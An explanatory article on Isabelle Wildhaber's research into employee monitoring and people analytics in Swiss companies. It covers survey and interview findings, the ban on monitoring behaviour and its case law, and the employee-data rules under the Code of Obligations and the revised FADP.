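# Isabelle Wildhaber on employee monitoring and wearables under Swiss law

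## What Wildhaber's team found in Swiss companies

Isabelle Wildhaber (born 1973) is a Swiss legal scholar and professor of private and commercial law, with an emphasis on labour law, at the University of St. Gallen, where she also directs a research institute on work. Since 2017, part of her research has dealt with employee monitoring. It covers what employers record about their staff, what they do with the records, and what Swiss law allows. In addition to legal analysis, she has conducted surveys and interviews in Swiss companies with colleagues from management and business ethics.

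Wildhaber worked on the law of new technologies before she turned to employee monitoring. Her *Curriculum Vitae* at the University of St. Gallen lists early research on liability for biotechnology, a year at Harvard as an assistant in internet law, and a long project on labour law in company restructurings. In 2015 she co-organised a conference on machines that make decisions autonomously. A conference on the law of robots followed in 2016, with Melinda Lohmann, later her co-author on discrimination by algorithms. By October 2018 she was running a conference on big data at work.

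By then she was a principal investigator in "Big Brother in Swiss companies?", a St. Gallen project led by Antoinette Weibel and funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation under its Big Data programme. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Completed research projects*, nobody until then had reliable data on how Swiss companies used big data to manage their staff. The university's *Big Data or Big Brother?* set out a plan with four parts: interviews with experts, a survey of companies, case studies of leading companies, and a factorial survey, in which respondents judge invented situations whose details the researchers vary.

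Wildhaber and Isabel Ebert later used the results in *Beteiligung der Arbeitnehmenden beim Einsatz von ADM-Systemen am Arbeitsplatz* (2023), a legal opinion on how far employees have a say when their employer introduces automated systems. The union syndicom, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the opinion, and the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch CH framed its questions. The survey and interviews were publicly funded and predate the commission, but Wildhaber and Ebert analysed the data afresh for the opinion.

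### The law in outline

No single Swiss statute governs monitoring at work. Several bodies of law apply together, and an employer has to satisfy all of them:

- Employment contract law, in the Code of Obligations (CO), obliges the employer to protect the employee's personality and health (Art. 328). It limits the processing of employee data to what concerns suitability for the job or the performance of the contract (Art. 328b).
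- Health protection law contains a ban on systems meant to monitor employees' behaviour at work, in Art. 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Employment Act (EmpO 3).
- Data protection law, in the Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP), sets principles for all handling of personal data, among them that the purpose must be recognisable to the person concerned. The fully revised act has been in force since 1 September 2023.
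- The Participation Act, in force since 1994, gives employees rights to information and consultation, including on health protection.

Bans on discrimination and the Civil Code's general protection of personality also apply, and a company must comply with all of these rules. In the companies the team visited, Wildhaber and Ebert report applications that employment law would have allowed but data protection law did not, typically because the company wanted to use the same personal data for several purposes and had not told the employees.

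### What is new about people analytics

People analytics is the use of software to analyze data about employees in order to support or make personnel decisions. Employers monitored their staff electronically long before it existed, but an employer who uses a camera over a till or a log of phone calls collects only one kind of information in one place.

Wildhaber and Ebert see three differences. First, the data are more varied, because the employer can now draw on sensor readings, location tracks and logs of social media activity as well as performance ratings, sick days and salaries. Second, the systems are linked. Third, the software has become better at analysis. Gabriel Kasper took his doctorate within the project. In a summary of his thesis, the Council of Europe's *People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, he explains that the links matter so much because combining data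 sets can reveal things about an employee that the separate sets do not. He also stresses that data collection now happens everywhere, since a phone or a wearable (a device worn on the body that records data such as movement, location or heart rate) can accompany an employee around the clock.

The 2023 legal opinion uses a second term, automated decision-making system, or ADM system. It covers any system that predicts, recommends, influences or makes a decision about people, whether or not a human has the last word. The system need not be artificial intelligence in the strict sense, so both a plain statistical evaluation and a machine learning forecast can qualify. The definition is wide because the interviews showed that people usually followed the system's suggestion and overrode it only occasionally and reluctantly. A person still supervises or decides in most systems, so a definition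 limited to full automation would leave out most of those that affect employees.

The project sorted the uses into five areas, based on a literature review and 27 interviews with experts. In recruiting, software makes a first selection among applicants, sends them reminders or holds automated conversations with them. Performance management includes tracking keystrokes and internet use, and analysing how long tasks take. Retention and transition covers staff surveys, dashboards that combine personnel data, and career planning tools. In compliance management, companies look for signs of misconduct such as insider trading or sexual harassment. The last area is the design of work and the workplace. Swissinfo's *Your employer might be watching you. Should you care?* describes a case that fits this area, in which an employee of the University of Applied Sciences in Lucerne found an infrared sensor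 under his desk. The university said that it had told staff beforehand and only wanted to know how many desks were in use, but some employees still felt watched.

### How many companies use it

In 2018 the team asked large Swiss companies in an online survey whether they used particular IT-based tools for managing staff. Of the 158 that took part, 102 (64.6%) used at least one. The team repeated the survey in 2020. Wildhaber and Ebert give the 2020 results by area, and Swissinfo gives those for 2018.

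| Area of use | 2018 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention and transition | 61% | 63% | +2 |
| Performance management | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| Recruiting and hiring | 21% | 39% | +18 |
| Design of work and workplace | 38% | 36% | −2 |
| Compliance management | 18% | 22% | +4 |

The opinion gives the changes as percentages, but the two sets of figures show that they are percentage points. The figure for recruiting tools, for example, rose by 18 percentage points, from 21% to 39%, and so nearly doubled. Wildhaber and Ebert present the 2020 figures in one place as shares of all the companies surveyed and in another as shares of the companies that use such tools. The first reading is much more likely, because Swissinfo describes the matching 2018 figures as shares of all the companies in the survey (a number it rounds to 160). If so, nearly every company that used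 any tool in 2018 used one for retention.

Not every change in the table is necessarily a trend. The opinion doesn't give the number of participants with the 2020 percentages, and the two rounds may have surveyed different companies. If both rounds had been random samples of about 158 companies, chance could have produced differences of around ten points. The rise in recruiting is larger than that, the rise in performance management is about that size, and the other three changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

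Most companies used tools with fairly simple algorithms. Much of retention, the area with the highest share of users, consisted of low-tech online questionnaires, so a high share does not imply close surveillance. Weibel told Swissinfo that most of the actual monitoring was in compliance, the area with the lowest share, and that only a few companies were trying techniques such as reading employees' mood from their texts. She attributed this restraint partly to Swiss law, saying that companies preferred to test new tools in markets like the United States, where more is allowed.

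Wildhaber and Ebert call automated tracking of keystrokes and internet use widespread, yet only 22% of respondents agreed fully or almost fully that their company observed how employees behave and work together. The tracking may have been less common than "widespread" suggests, or personnel departments may not think of a log on the company network as observing anyone.

That second possibility points to the survey's main weakness, which is that the respondents were mainly people in charge of personnel. They know what their department has bought, but they may know less about what the IT or logistics department runs, and they have some reason to describe their company favourably. Schafheitle, Weibel and Rickert (2022), in *Exploring the Chemistry of Datafication Control*, describe the project's survey data in more detail and count 159 respondents. They call it a convenience sample, meaning that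 the researchers took the companies they could get instead of drawing them at random. The researchers had planned to survey 1,200. Finance and insurance supplied 22% of the companies, manufacturing 19% and public administration with social insurance 12%. Almost 95% had at least 250 employees. The often-repeated statement that two thirds of large Swiss companies use people analytics therefore applies only to the companies that answered, and it does not cover small firms.

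The figures are also old. Both rounds took place before generative AI reached offices, and employers can now have a language model summarise or assess written work at a scale that the designers of the 2018 questionnaire could not anticipate. Gerber's *HR Analytics zwischen Anspruch und Wirklichkeit* (2024) reports on a later Swiss survey of 133 companies and 12 follow-up interviews. *Datenqualität und Wirksamkeit verbessern*, by Gerber, Krause and Probst, reports that Swiss companies used personnel analytics mostly to describe and diagnose, working from basic staff records and questionnaires. That agrees with the St. Gallen finding of many tools and modest algorithms. But this research covered analytics in general, and its results cannot show whether monitoring has grown since 2020.

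### Inside five companies

The case studies show how employees and managers dealt with the measurements, which percentages cannot show. Between 2018 and 2020 the researchers interviewed 20 to 25 employees and managers in each of five large Swiss corporations. The summary of Kasper's thesis at the Council of Europe gives a total of over 100 interviews. For confidentiality, Wildhaber and Ebert name no company and report only aggregate results.

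The tools varied considerably. Logistics companies used software to plan routes and monitor driving, both to check whether drivers followed traffic rules and to encourage them to save fuel. Service companies had assistant tools for career planning and for spotting talent among their own staff. Insurers used systems that accompanied the work itself, such as claims handling.

The sharpest complaints came from employees whose work the employer timed. Some systems measured exactly how long a task such as a delivery took, but not things that affect the time, such as weather and traffic. Employees told the interviewers that managers then confronted them, asking, "What did you do in those eight minutes?" The managers would add that the two houses were 30 metres apart and the trip should have taken 30 seconds. The delay could have had many innocent causes, but the system recorded none of them.

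The measurements were sometimes wrong. The software made no allowance for snowy and icy roads, where careful drivers slow down and use low gears. Some companies nevertheless treated the readings as indisputable and disciplined drivers for going too slowly or driving in low gear. This penalised safe driving, which the system was partly meant to promote.

Employees had no doubt that their boss was responsible for such decisions, but most managers pushed the responsibility away. One said in effect that it was not his fault because the cause was technical. Wildhaber and Ebert call this a diffusion of responsibility and consider it very problematic where one side depends on the other for its job and evaluation. It looks worse given their finding that people seldom override a system's suggestion, since the manager follows the output and then cites it as the reason, leaving the employee with nobody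 to argue with. Ebert and Wildhaber had already argued in *Piercing the Veil of Opacity* (2021) that responsibility should stay primarily with the employer, as the operator of the system, and that strong human oversight should anchor it.

Other companies used the same kind of data differently. They had worked on what managers called an error culture, some of them through "data culture" initiatives or boards. Their managers and employees treated the data mainly as a topic for the regular performance review, where a driver could explain, for example, that a low speed on a January morning was due to ice. One manager said that people should learn from their mistakes and not feel exposed. The companies differed mainly in what managers were prepared to conclude from the data before hearing from the employee, and much less in their technology.

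How companies told their staff about the systems also mattered. Some only put a document on the intranet, and many of their employees did not know what the system measured, when, or which decisions depended on it. Others started with a pilot project and appointed employees as "power users" to explain the technology to colleagues and collect praise and complaints. This made it easier to speak frankly, but it was often unclear whether the feedback had any influence once the whole company used the system. A third group ran large campaigns about data, and their employees were on average better informed. Even so, many employees felt during the introductory phases that their employer had brought in the technology without warning.

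Wildhaber and Ebert found that employees tricked systems they did not accept, so the data often no longer reflected what the company had set out to measure. Employers therefore have a selfish reason to use monitoring gently. Punishing people for their readings encourages them to improve those readings by any means, which leaves the company knowing less about their work than before. Careful information, a chance to take part and a learning culture all raised acceptance. Employees can also refuse monitoring if the employer lets them. Swissinfo reports that about half of the employees asked to join a pilot at the telecommunications company Swisscom declined. The pilot used mobile phone and email data to find out which kinds of collaboration increased stress.

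The project set out to study leading companies and identify good practice, so the punished drivers did not come from a sample picked for its abuses. But interviews at five corporations cannot show how common such discipline is. They also cannot settle whether the learning culture caused the better results, because timing a delivery is a blunter use of data than recommending a career step, and companies with milder tools may find it easier to be relaxed about errors.

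Schafheitle and colleagues used the survey data to look for combinations of practices that went together with high trust inside companies. They found four, and in all of them the company had made an effort to build the employees' point of view into the system. When it had done so, neither extensive data collection nor automated instructions damaged trust by themselves. This fits what the interviewers heard, but it is only a partial check because personnel managers again rated the trust, and the drivers on the icy roads might have rated it differently.

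## The ban on monitoring behaviour, applied to wearables and tracking

Some of the companies in the St. Gallen study disciplined drivers based on tracking data. Whether a Swiss employer may run a tracking system at all depends mainly on Art. 26 EmpO 3. Paragraph 1 forbids monitoring and control systems whose purpose is to monitor how employees behave at work. Paragraph 2 allows systems that the employer needs for other reasons, such as safety or the organisation of work, but the employer must design and place them so that they do not impair employees' health or freedom of movement.

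The provision is public law, and cantonal labour inspectorates enforce it. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) explains in its 2015 brochure for employers, *Technische Überwachung am Arbeitsplatz*, that employer and employee cannot agree to set it aside. An employee's consent therefore does not make a prohibited system lawful, whatever role it plays in data protection law.

The ban is in an ordinance on health. Lienhart notes in *Big Boss Big Brother* that health there includes mental and social well-being as well as the absence of illness. According to SECO, people who know that someone is silently watching or listening may feel safer or burdened, and those under constant observation can feel threatened.

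### Which systems the ban covers

Art. 26 applies to any technical system that can record data about employees' behaviour. Wildhaber and Ebert take this definition, and a long list of examples, from SECO's official guidance on the ordinance. The examples include cameras, microphones, satellite tracking and other location systems, software that records activity on a computer or phone (such as spyware, web logs and logs of mouse and keyboard use), sensors for biometric or physiological data, and AI that analyses employee data. The list uses "activity trackers" to mean programs that log computer activity rather than fitness bands, but a wristband that records location or heart rate is covered by the items on location systems and physiological sensors.

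A system that fits the definition can still be lawful. SECO tells employers to check four points before they install one. The employer must have a reason for the system other than monitoring behaviour. The system must be necessary and proportionate for that reason, and the burden on the people concerned must be reasonable. The employer must have informed them and heard their views beforehand.

SECO concedes that employers often cannot rule out some monitoring of behaviour as a side effect. In that case, the employer must also show that no less intrusive measure would do and that the company's existence depends on the interest at stake. It must show credibly that it will never misuse data about personal behaviour to appraise or punish people. Few systems would meet these conditions if they were read literally, but SECO's own examples are more lenient. They include GPS in taxis and service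 technicians' vans, which is useful to those businesses but hardly necessary for their survival.

### Performance or behaviour

An employer may check how much work employees do and how well they do it, but the ban covers monitoring their behaviour. SECO writes that a sharp line between the two is often difficult or impossible to draw, and the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC), the Swiss data protection authority, agrees. The table compares SECO's examples with those in the FDPIC's *Monitoring systems in the workplace* and its page on cameras, *Monitoring employees*.

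| What the employer records | SECO | FDPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls taken in a call centre | Permitted | Permitted |
| Number of parts produced | Permitted | Permitted |
| Routes of company vehicles, for route planning | Permitted | Permitted if the driver knows |
| Entry to the building by electronic badge | Not a monitoring system | Permitted |
| Video of a vault | Permitted, even continuously | Permitted where milder means fail |
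| Continuous video of staff at a shop till | Prohibited | Not recommended |
| Mouse and keyboard logs | A monitoring system | May breach the ban, depending on use |

Most of the permitted examples count a result, such as a call or a finished part, while the doubtful ones follow the person who produces it. This distinction is a helpful rule of thumb, but it depends on how detailed the measurement is. A daily total of calls gives some indication of output, while a minute-by-minute log of the same calls also shows when someone went to the toilet.

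How the employer later uses the data also matters. According to SECO, an employer may evaluate recordings for the quantity and quality of work. If it uses the same recordings to assess personal behaviour for a staff appraisal, it misuses the data and risks a complaint to the labour inspectorate and claims for damages. A dispatcher may therefore lawfully use a record of a van's route to plan the next day's deliveries, but it is much harder to defend a manager using that record to question a driver about eight missing minutes.

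Prinz and Dehmelt's law-firm article for personnel managers, *Überwachung von Mitarbeitenden*, also starts from SECO's definition. However, SECO's guidance does not bind the courts, and the Federal Supreme Court has not always read Art. 26 in the same way.

### What the Federal Supreme Court decided

Wildhaber and Ebert report that in BGE 130 II 425 (2004), a case about GPS tracking in company vehicles, the court's second public law division held that the employer's reasons and aims count for more than the type of monitoring or its effects. Art. 26 prohibits a system that serves solely or mainly to monitor behaviour as such. A system that monitors behaviour can still be lawful if the employer has a legitimate reason for it, such as safety or work planning. The court also required that the system be proportionate to its aim and that the employer inform employees in advance.

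Under this test, the same GPS unit can be lawful in one company and unlawful in another, depending on the employer's purpose. The weakness is that employers state their own purposes, and few will admit that they want to monitor their staff. The proportionality requirement partly corrects this. The FDPIC expects employers to check first whether they could achieve their goal less intrusively, and an employer with a pretext will struggle to explain why it needs so much data.

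Five years later, in judgment 6B_536/2009, the criminal division of the same court put the effect on health first. A jeweller had reported an employee for theft, and surveillance footage showed her taking cash. The court ruled that the footage could serve as evidence.

The court began with the powers of the Federal Council, the Swiss government, which had issued the ordinance. The government needs a basis in an act of parliament for such rules, and the court found no sufficient basis for a rule on monitoring employees as such. It therefore read paragraph 1 narrowly, as a health rule, forbidding systems that monitor behaviour only insofar as they are liable to impair employees' health or well-being. The court rejected the government's apparent assumption that monitoring aimed at behaviour is inherently harmful. It treated purpose as one criterion among several, alongside the frequency and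 duration of the monitoring. Even a system that mainly targets behaviour can be lawful if it records employees only sporadically and briefly.

Wildhaber and Ebert write that the employee took the money from the till, but the FDPIC lists the case as a theft from the shop's vault. The vault fits the reasoning better, because staff go there only occasionally, whereas a camera over a busy till would film someone all day.

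The two judgments lead to different results when an employer monitors behaviour deliberately but rarely. Such a system is unlawful under the 2004 test because of its aim, but may be lawful under the 2009 test. The judgments also place different emphasis on the effects of a system that was introduced for a good reason but wears people down. The 2004 judgment treats these effects as secondary, although they still count under paragraph 2 and the requirement of proportionality. The judgments also differ on the basis of the ban, because the 2004 court had expressly confirmed that Art. 26 was lawful.

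In BGE 139 II 7 (2013), a public employer suspected an official of using his work computer for private purposes and secretly installed spyware on it. The Federal Supreme Court confirmed that the surveillance was unlawful and the evidence inadmissible, which removed the basis for his dismissal. Wildhaber and Ebert conclude from the judgment that some monitoring can be legitimate, but that secret and comprehensive measures will often intrude too far on privacy.

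This result is easy to justify by the employer's purpose, which was to find out what one man was doing, but harder to justify by health alone. Spyware causes no stress as long as nobody knows about it, so a test based only on health would be most lenient towards the most secretive employer. Other rules also cover covert monitoring. The FDPIC considers covert monitoring of employees a breach of good faith under the FADP, and the employer's general duty to respect the employee's personality applies whether or not anyone falls ill.

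A dismissal can be valid even if some of the employer's monitoring was unlawful. In BGE 143 II 443, the Federal Supreme Court upheld the summary dismissal of an employee who had repeatedly visited pornographic websites at work, even though data protection breaches made part of the employer's analysis of internet use inadmissible. The court went further in BGE 145 IV 42, ordering the destruction of recordings that police had made of a company's staff after thefts, without the necessary court authorisation.

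### How much room is left

Wildhaber and Ebert conclude that monitoring behaviour with an ADM system is not unlawful from the outset, as long as the employer uses it proportionately in the sense of the 2009 judgment. They read the judgment correctly, but it leaves less room for people analytics than it may seem to. The court had in mind monitoring that records employees sporadically and briefly, while most ADM systems are useful to employers because they record all the time. A keyboard log that runs for eight hours a day is still continuous monitoring, even if a manager opens it only once a month.

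The 2009 judgment is also weak support because it concerned a question of evidence in a theft case, and the court did not include it in its official collection of leading decisions, unlike the judgments of 2004 and 2013. Later case law has not clearly adopted it. Omnilex, a legal commentary service, quotes a judgment from 2023 or later that, citing both leading decisions, still describes unlawful monitoring as monitoring directed solely or essentially at behaviour.

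Wildhaber and Ebert cite a stricter view from Wolfgang Portmann and Roger Rudolph, who argue in a commentary on the Code of Obligations that monitoring is unlawful even if behaviour is only one of its aims. An employer who monitored staff to save fuel and enforce discipline would then break the law even if saving fuel were the main aim. This reading is easier to apply because nobody has to work out which motive weighed more. It could still allow systems that record behaviour as an unwanted by-product.

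The FDPIC's current position is hard to reconcile with the 2009 judgment. It regards detailed analysis of employees' activities as prohibited if it serves to monitor their behaviour, whether continuously or through periodic checks and samples. SECO likewise says the ban covers systems that record individual behaviour constantly or at times. The FDPIC bases its account of Art. 26 on the GPS case and lists the 2009 judgment on its page about cameras, but does not discuss the health test. Wildhaber and Ebert have the better argument that a court could allow occasional monitoring of behaviour, but an employer who relies on it should expect to have to persuade a court, because both authorities take the opposite view.

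They do not recommend monitoring employees as much as the law allows. They think unnecessary monitoring that strains employees' mental health is in the interest of neither employers nor employees, since healthy workplaces can reduce absences and raise productivity.

### Home offices and wearables

The ban also protects people who work from home. In *Gesundheitsschutz und Arbeitszeitvorschriften im Homeoffice*, Wildhaber and Pietruszak explain that the Employment Act generally covers home offices and that its health rules apply wherever the work takes place. Art. 26 is one of those rules, so it also protects senior managers, whom the act exempts from its limits on working time but not from its health provisions. The FDPIC mentions teleworking when it warns about spyware and keyboard logs.

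Wildhaber and Pietruszak point out that the health rules of the country where the employee works apply, so the Swiss act generally does not cover a home office abroad. If an employee lives in Konstanz and works for a company in St. Gallen, logging activity on their laptop can fall under Art. 26 when they work at the office and under German rules when they work from home.

According to Wildhaber and Pietruszak, employees may also refuse to work, on full pay, if the employer fails to take necessary and reasonable health measures. In principle, this could extend to a monitoring system that makes people ill. But the limits of Art. 26 are unclear, so an employee who stopped work over keyboard logging would be taking a considerable risk.

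Wildhaber has often commented on monitoring in the press. *Outreach*, the University of St. Gallen's list of her media appearances, includes a December 2020 article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on electronic monitoring in home offices, for which she explained the team's research and the law. In July 2021 the magazine *Anavant* published an article on which kinds of technical monitoring the law allows. In December 2023 she gave the *Handelszeitung* an interview on monitoring and "fake work". An interview with her that month in the French-language magazine *PME* was headlined with her warning that employers should take care not to overstep the mark.

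Wildhaber has said little about wearables in particular, so how her reading of Art. 26 applies to them has to be inferred. In their account of the ban, Wildhaber and Ebert mention sensors for bodily data only as an item in SECO's list. Kasper and Wildhaber (2019), in *Big Data am Arbeitsplatz*, examined people analytics as a whole, and Wildhaber and Ebert draw on that work mainly for the rules on employee data. None of the headlines in the university's list between mid-2020 and September 2024 mentions wearables. The closest is from an August 2020 NZZ article on companies and sports clubs that installed fever screening, in which she commented on the employment law. By contrast, Kaufmann and Schuerch (2021), in *Digitalisierung und Privatsphäre im Arbeitsverhältnis*, treated workplace wearables as a separate scenario from cameras and location tracking.

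### An invented example: the wristband in the warehouse

Suppose a warehouse operator gives its order pickers a wristband that measures skin temperature, heart rate and movement. When the readings suggest heat stress, the band vibrates and the wearer takes a break in a cool room. The readings stay on the band. The operator explained all this to the staff before handing out the bands.

The band is a monitoring system in SECO's sense, because heart rate and movement show when somebody is resting. Its purpose is safety, so it passes the 2004 test if it is proportionate. To show that it is, the operator would have to explain why a wall thermometer and fixed breaks are not enough, and could answer that people tolerate heat differently. The band also passes the 2009 test with little difficulty. Some pickers may dislike being measured all day, but nobody else sees the readings and the band protects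 their health. Portmann and Rudolph would have no reason to object, since the operator isn't also trying to find out how people behave. The operator still needs a basis in data protection law for handling health data.

Now suppose that the operator sends the movement data to the shift manager's screen, where software ranks the pickers by pace. The scanners already measure output by counting the orders each person picks. Pace shows how someone moves between the shelves, including when they slow down and stop. The FDPIC lists the automated evaluation of movement among the uses of AI that may breach the ban, and a court applying the 2004 test could well find that the ranking mainly monitors behaviour. The operator will argue that pace is performance, which it may measure. Even if the court agreed, the scanner count would be a less intrusive way to measure performance, so the ranking would probably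 be disproportionate.

The 2009 test leads to the same result for different reasons. The band records every minute of every shift, and a ranking puts constant pressure on the people near the bottom. A picker who feels the band vibrate to warn of heat may skip the break to keep their place, which would defeat the purpose of the warning. The employees would not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill, because the test is only whether the monitoring is liable to impair health or well-being. If the operator had introduced the ranking without telling the employees, the spyware judgment would also count against it.

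According to SECO's brochure, an employer who uses monitoring data beyond the declared purpose to evaluate behaviour must switch off and remove the system and, if necessary, replace it with a lawful measure. The operator could therefore lose the heat warning along with the ranking, and would have to protect its staff from the heat in some other way.

The result is less certain if the operator measures pace for only one announced hour a month, to see who dawdles. The aim is clearly to monitor behaviour, so the measurement is prohibited under both the 2004 test and Portmann and Rudolph's reading. The operator has an arguable case under the 2009 judgment, and therefore under Wildhaber and Ebert's view, because the monitoring is rare and short. The FDPIC would count it as a prohibited periodic check. A labour inspector who follows SECO's brochure would probably object too, and the operator would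 then have to argue the point in court.

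## When an employer may process employees' data

A monitoring system that complies with the ban on monitoring behaviour, as the heat-warning wristband does, must also follow the rules on employee data. These rules come mainly from Art. 328b CO and the FADP, and lawyers argued for years about how the two interact. The answer determines what an employer may do with data that have little to do with the job.

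### The two grounds in Art. 328b

Art. 328b lets an employer process data about an employee that concern the employee's suitability for the job or are needed to perform the employment contract. Wildhaber and Ebert explain that the article applies directly during and after employment, and by analogy to job applicants.

Swiss law has hardly settled which data may count towards suitability. Wildhaber and Ebert would exclude data unrelated to work, even if the data correlate with job performance. Wildhaber had already taken this view with Kasper. Suppose an employer finds that people who post on social media after midnight tend to resign early. On this view, the employer may not use the pattern to sort applicants, even if it is real. If anything that predicts performance "concerned" suitability, the article would hardly limit employers, because with enough data almost everything about a person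 correlates with something.

They would apply Swiss law's principles for handwriting analysis and psychological aptitude tests to software that screens an applicant's personality, because the scientific value of all these methods is disputed. The applicant would have to agree expressly beforehand. The analysis could cover only suitability for the job, and its results would have to be objective, reliable and verifiable.

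Employers that use recruiting software often analyse their most successful employees and look for applicants who resemble them. Wildhaber and Ebert point out that the first ground does not cover this analysis of employees' data, because it is used to assess the applicants' suitability, not their own, and that the employees could often challenge it successfully under the FADP. An employer can avoid the problem by analysing so many employees that nobody can identify individuals without disproportionate effort.

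The second ground includes administrative tasks such as reporting to the social insurance authorities. Wildhaber and Ebert first describe a strict test, under which an employer may not process the data if a milder measure would work equally well. They then say that processing will probably only need to be useful for performing the contract, because most ADM systems rest on business considerations. Those considerations are a weak reason for the law to adopt the looser test, though they explain why employers want it.

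At Wildhaber's conference on big data at work, the lawyers David Vasella and David Rosenthal argued that Art. 328b adds no further restriction on processing employees' data. According to Pais and Ammann's conference report, they relied on a 2016 judgment of the Zurich High Court, which counted everything connected with the employment contract as part of performing it.

### The Geneva phone case

Scholars disagreed more sharply about data that fall outside both grounds. Some read Art. 328b as a prohibition, so no justification could make such processing lawful. The Zurich High Court took this view in March 2019. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data protection law, it held that processing without a sufficient link to the job is unlawful even if the FADP would allow it or the employee consents. Other scholars saw the article as a version of two general principles, proportionality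 and purpose limitation, so an employer that departs from them can still rely on the justifications in the FADP, which are consent, an overriding private or public interest, and a statute.

The Federal Supreme Court sided with the second group in judgment 4A_518/2020 of 25 August 2021. According to the cantonal appeal judgment in the case, the Cour de justice de Genève's *CAPH/163/2020* (2020), the employer was a company that ran language-training centres. It gave its director of operations a phone for business use only and reserved the right to check how he used it.

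Raedler (2021), in *La fouille illicite de messages privés par l'employeur*, recounts what followed. After tensions over workload and overtime, the company gave the director notice in November 2016. A month later it dismissed him with immediate effect for alleged obscene remarks and conduct. At the company's invitation, he deleted his private data before returning the phone. In April 2017 the managing director asked his daughter to recover the data. She had trouble retrieving the deleted WhatsApp messages from the phone but easily opened the iCloud account using the phone number. The company then used private chats and intimate emails against its former director in court.

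Wildhaber and Ebert describe the case differently, saying that an airline dismissed a woman after a computer-based test identified her as a security risk. Those facts match a German case they discuss directly afterwards. They appear to have mixed up the two, but their account of the legal point is correct.

The Federal Supreme Court accepted that gathering evidence for an employment lawsuit can fall within Art. 328b. But it found that the company had gone too far, because it could have questioned colleagues and called them as witnesses. The court upheld CHF 5,000 in compensation for the director and the exclusion of the private messages as evidence, despite the business-only rule and the absence of a "private" label on the messages. The commentator Hirsch suggests a milder option for employers who want to disprove overtime. They could black out the private content of emails in the work mailbox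 and still show that the employee spent time on private matters.

On the disputed question, the court said that processing outside Art. 328b is presumed unlawful and needs another justification under the FADP. It did not discuss the competing theories in detail, and the remark did not decide the case, because the company's purpose could fall within Art. 328b and the company lost on proportionality. But Raedler notes that the court had already implied the same in a judgment of June 2019.

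Raedler approves of this presumption because it gives Art. 328b a function of its own by requiring employers to justify collecting data unrelated to the job. He criticises the court's corresponding presumption that processing within Art. 328b is lawful. The court added that such processing must still comply with the FADP's principles, but processing that complies with them is normally lawful under the FADP anyway, so this second presumption is circular.

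Wildhaber and Ebert say the judgment gives employers somewhat more flexibility to use ADM systems. Reeves, Schneider and Vasella (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, also write that it leaves some room for employers' private interests. That room is probably small, because Wildhaber and Ebert point out that the Federal Supreme Court is very reluctant to accept that an employer's interest is overriding, and that hardly any statute calls for people analytics, which mostly serves commercial aims. An employer who wanted to use the midnight posts would therefore need a strong interest of its own or the applicants' consent.

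### Why consent is a weak basis

Under the FADP, consent must be informed and voluntary, and the person must not have withdrawn it. For sensitive data, which include health data, consent must also be express, so an employer who relies on it cannot infer it from silence. The rule does not require consent for every use of health data.

In the St. Gallen survey, 59% of companies had a general consent clause in the employment contract. Most of the others either obtained no consent or asked for it separately for each application. A general clause can hardly inform employees about a system that the employer buys after they sign the contract.

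Wildhaber and Ebert add that only 53% of employees understood what their employer analysed. The figure comes from the same survey, which went mainly to personnel managers, so it most likely shows what they believed about their staff. A survey of employees could well have produced a lower number. The interviews are better evidence here because employees themselves reported such gaps.

It is also doubtful how freely employees can consent. One employee told the interviewers that nobody has to take part, but that anyone who refuses will probably have a consultant watching them for a whole day. The FDPIC wrote in its 2018/2019 annual report that consent counts only to a limited extent in employment, because the employee is subordinate to the employer. Kasper concludes in the thesis summary at the Council of Europe that employees can give valid consent only in very rare cases. If the processing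 has no factual link to the job, he thinks employees can consent only if it benefits them. He also warns that people who are constantly asked for consent stop reading what they agree to.

Wildhaber and Ebert call consent a possible but very fragile basis for an ADM system. Swiss law permits pre-ticked consent boxes and has no strict ban on making a contract conditional on consent to unnecessary data processing. In practice, though, an employer that relies on consent loses that basis for every employee who withdraws it.

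Vasella and Rosenthal drew a different conclusion from the weakness of consent. In their view, employers usually do not need it, provided that they respect purpose limitation and proportionality, keep to data connected with the job and do not pass on sensitive data. This is because a private employer in Switzerland needs a justification only if the processing infringes the employee's personality, for example by breaching a data protection principle. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The FDPIC's guidance sounds stricter than the Swiss rule, because under it monitoring must be justified and the employer must weigh its interests against those of the employees.

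The operator's best argument for the heat-warning wristband is that Art. 328 CO requires it to protect its employees' health. Using the readings for that purpose is part of performing the contract, so the operator would not have to rely on consent. If it did ask for consent, pickers would have to be able to refuse the band and still get adequate breaks. Ranking pickers by pace would be much harder to defend, because it would use the readings for a new purpose.

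### What the revised FADP adds

The revised act, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über den Datenschutz* (2020), applies to AI as well as to older software. The FDPIC stressed this in *Geltendes Datenschutzgesetz ist auf KI direkt anwendbar* (2023), two months after the act came into force. Four of the act's provisions matter most at work.

| Provision | What it requires or allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
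| Art. 19 | The employer must say who is responsible, why it collects the data and who receives them | It need not explain every method of analysis |
| Art. 21 | The employer must disclose an automated individual decision and, on request, hear the employee and have a person review it | A person's involvement can take the decision outside the rule |
| Art. 22 | The employer must assess the risks in advance if the processing may pose a high risk | Employees have no right to take part |
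| Art. 51 | The FDPIC can order an employer to change or stop unlawful processing, or to delete data | The FDPIC cannot impose fines |

Wildhaber and Ebert consider Art. 19 very important for employees, but its effect depends on how precisely employers must state their purpose for processing data. Vasella and Rosenthal argued under the old law that people analytics is a means and not a purpose. In their view, a company that compares its teams' productivity does so to raise productivity and satisfaction, so it had to announce the analysis itself only if employees could not expect it or faced special risks. The revised act weakens this argument because the employer must now provide whatever information employees need to assert their rights, and a driver who is told only that the purpose is "to improve productivity" cannot use that to challenge a wrong measurement.

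An employer may later use personal data only for a purpose that it stated when collecting them, that was evident from the circumstances or that a statute provides for. Wildhaber and Ebert see a conflict between this rule and people analytics, because much of the value of data lies in reusing them and searching them for unexpected patterns.

The impact assessment under Art. 22 describes the planned processing, its risks and the measures against them. Kasper expects it to make employers think about risks continuously. His interviews suggest that they need this prompting, because the practitioners he met lacked the confidence and expertise to judge the risks of their own systems. He also proposes warning signs, including linked systems and a shift from learning about staff to acting on that knowledge.

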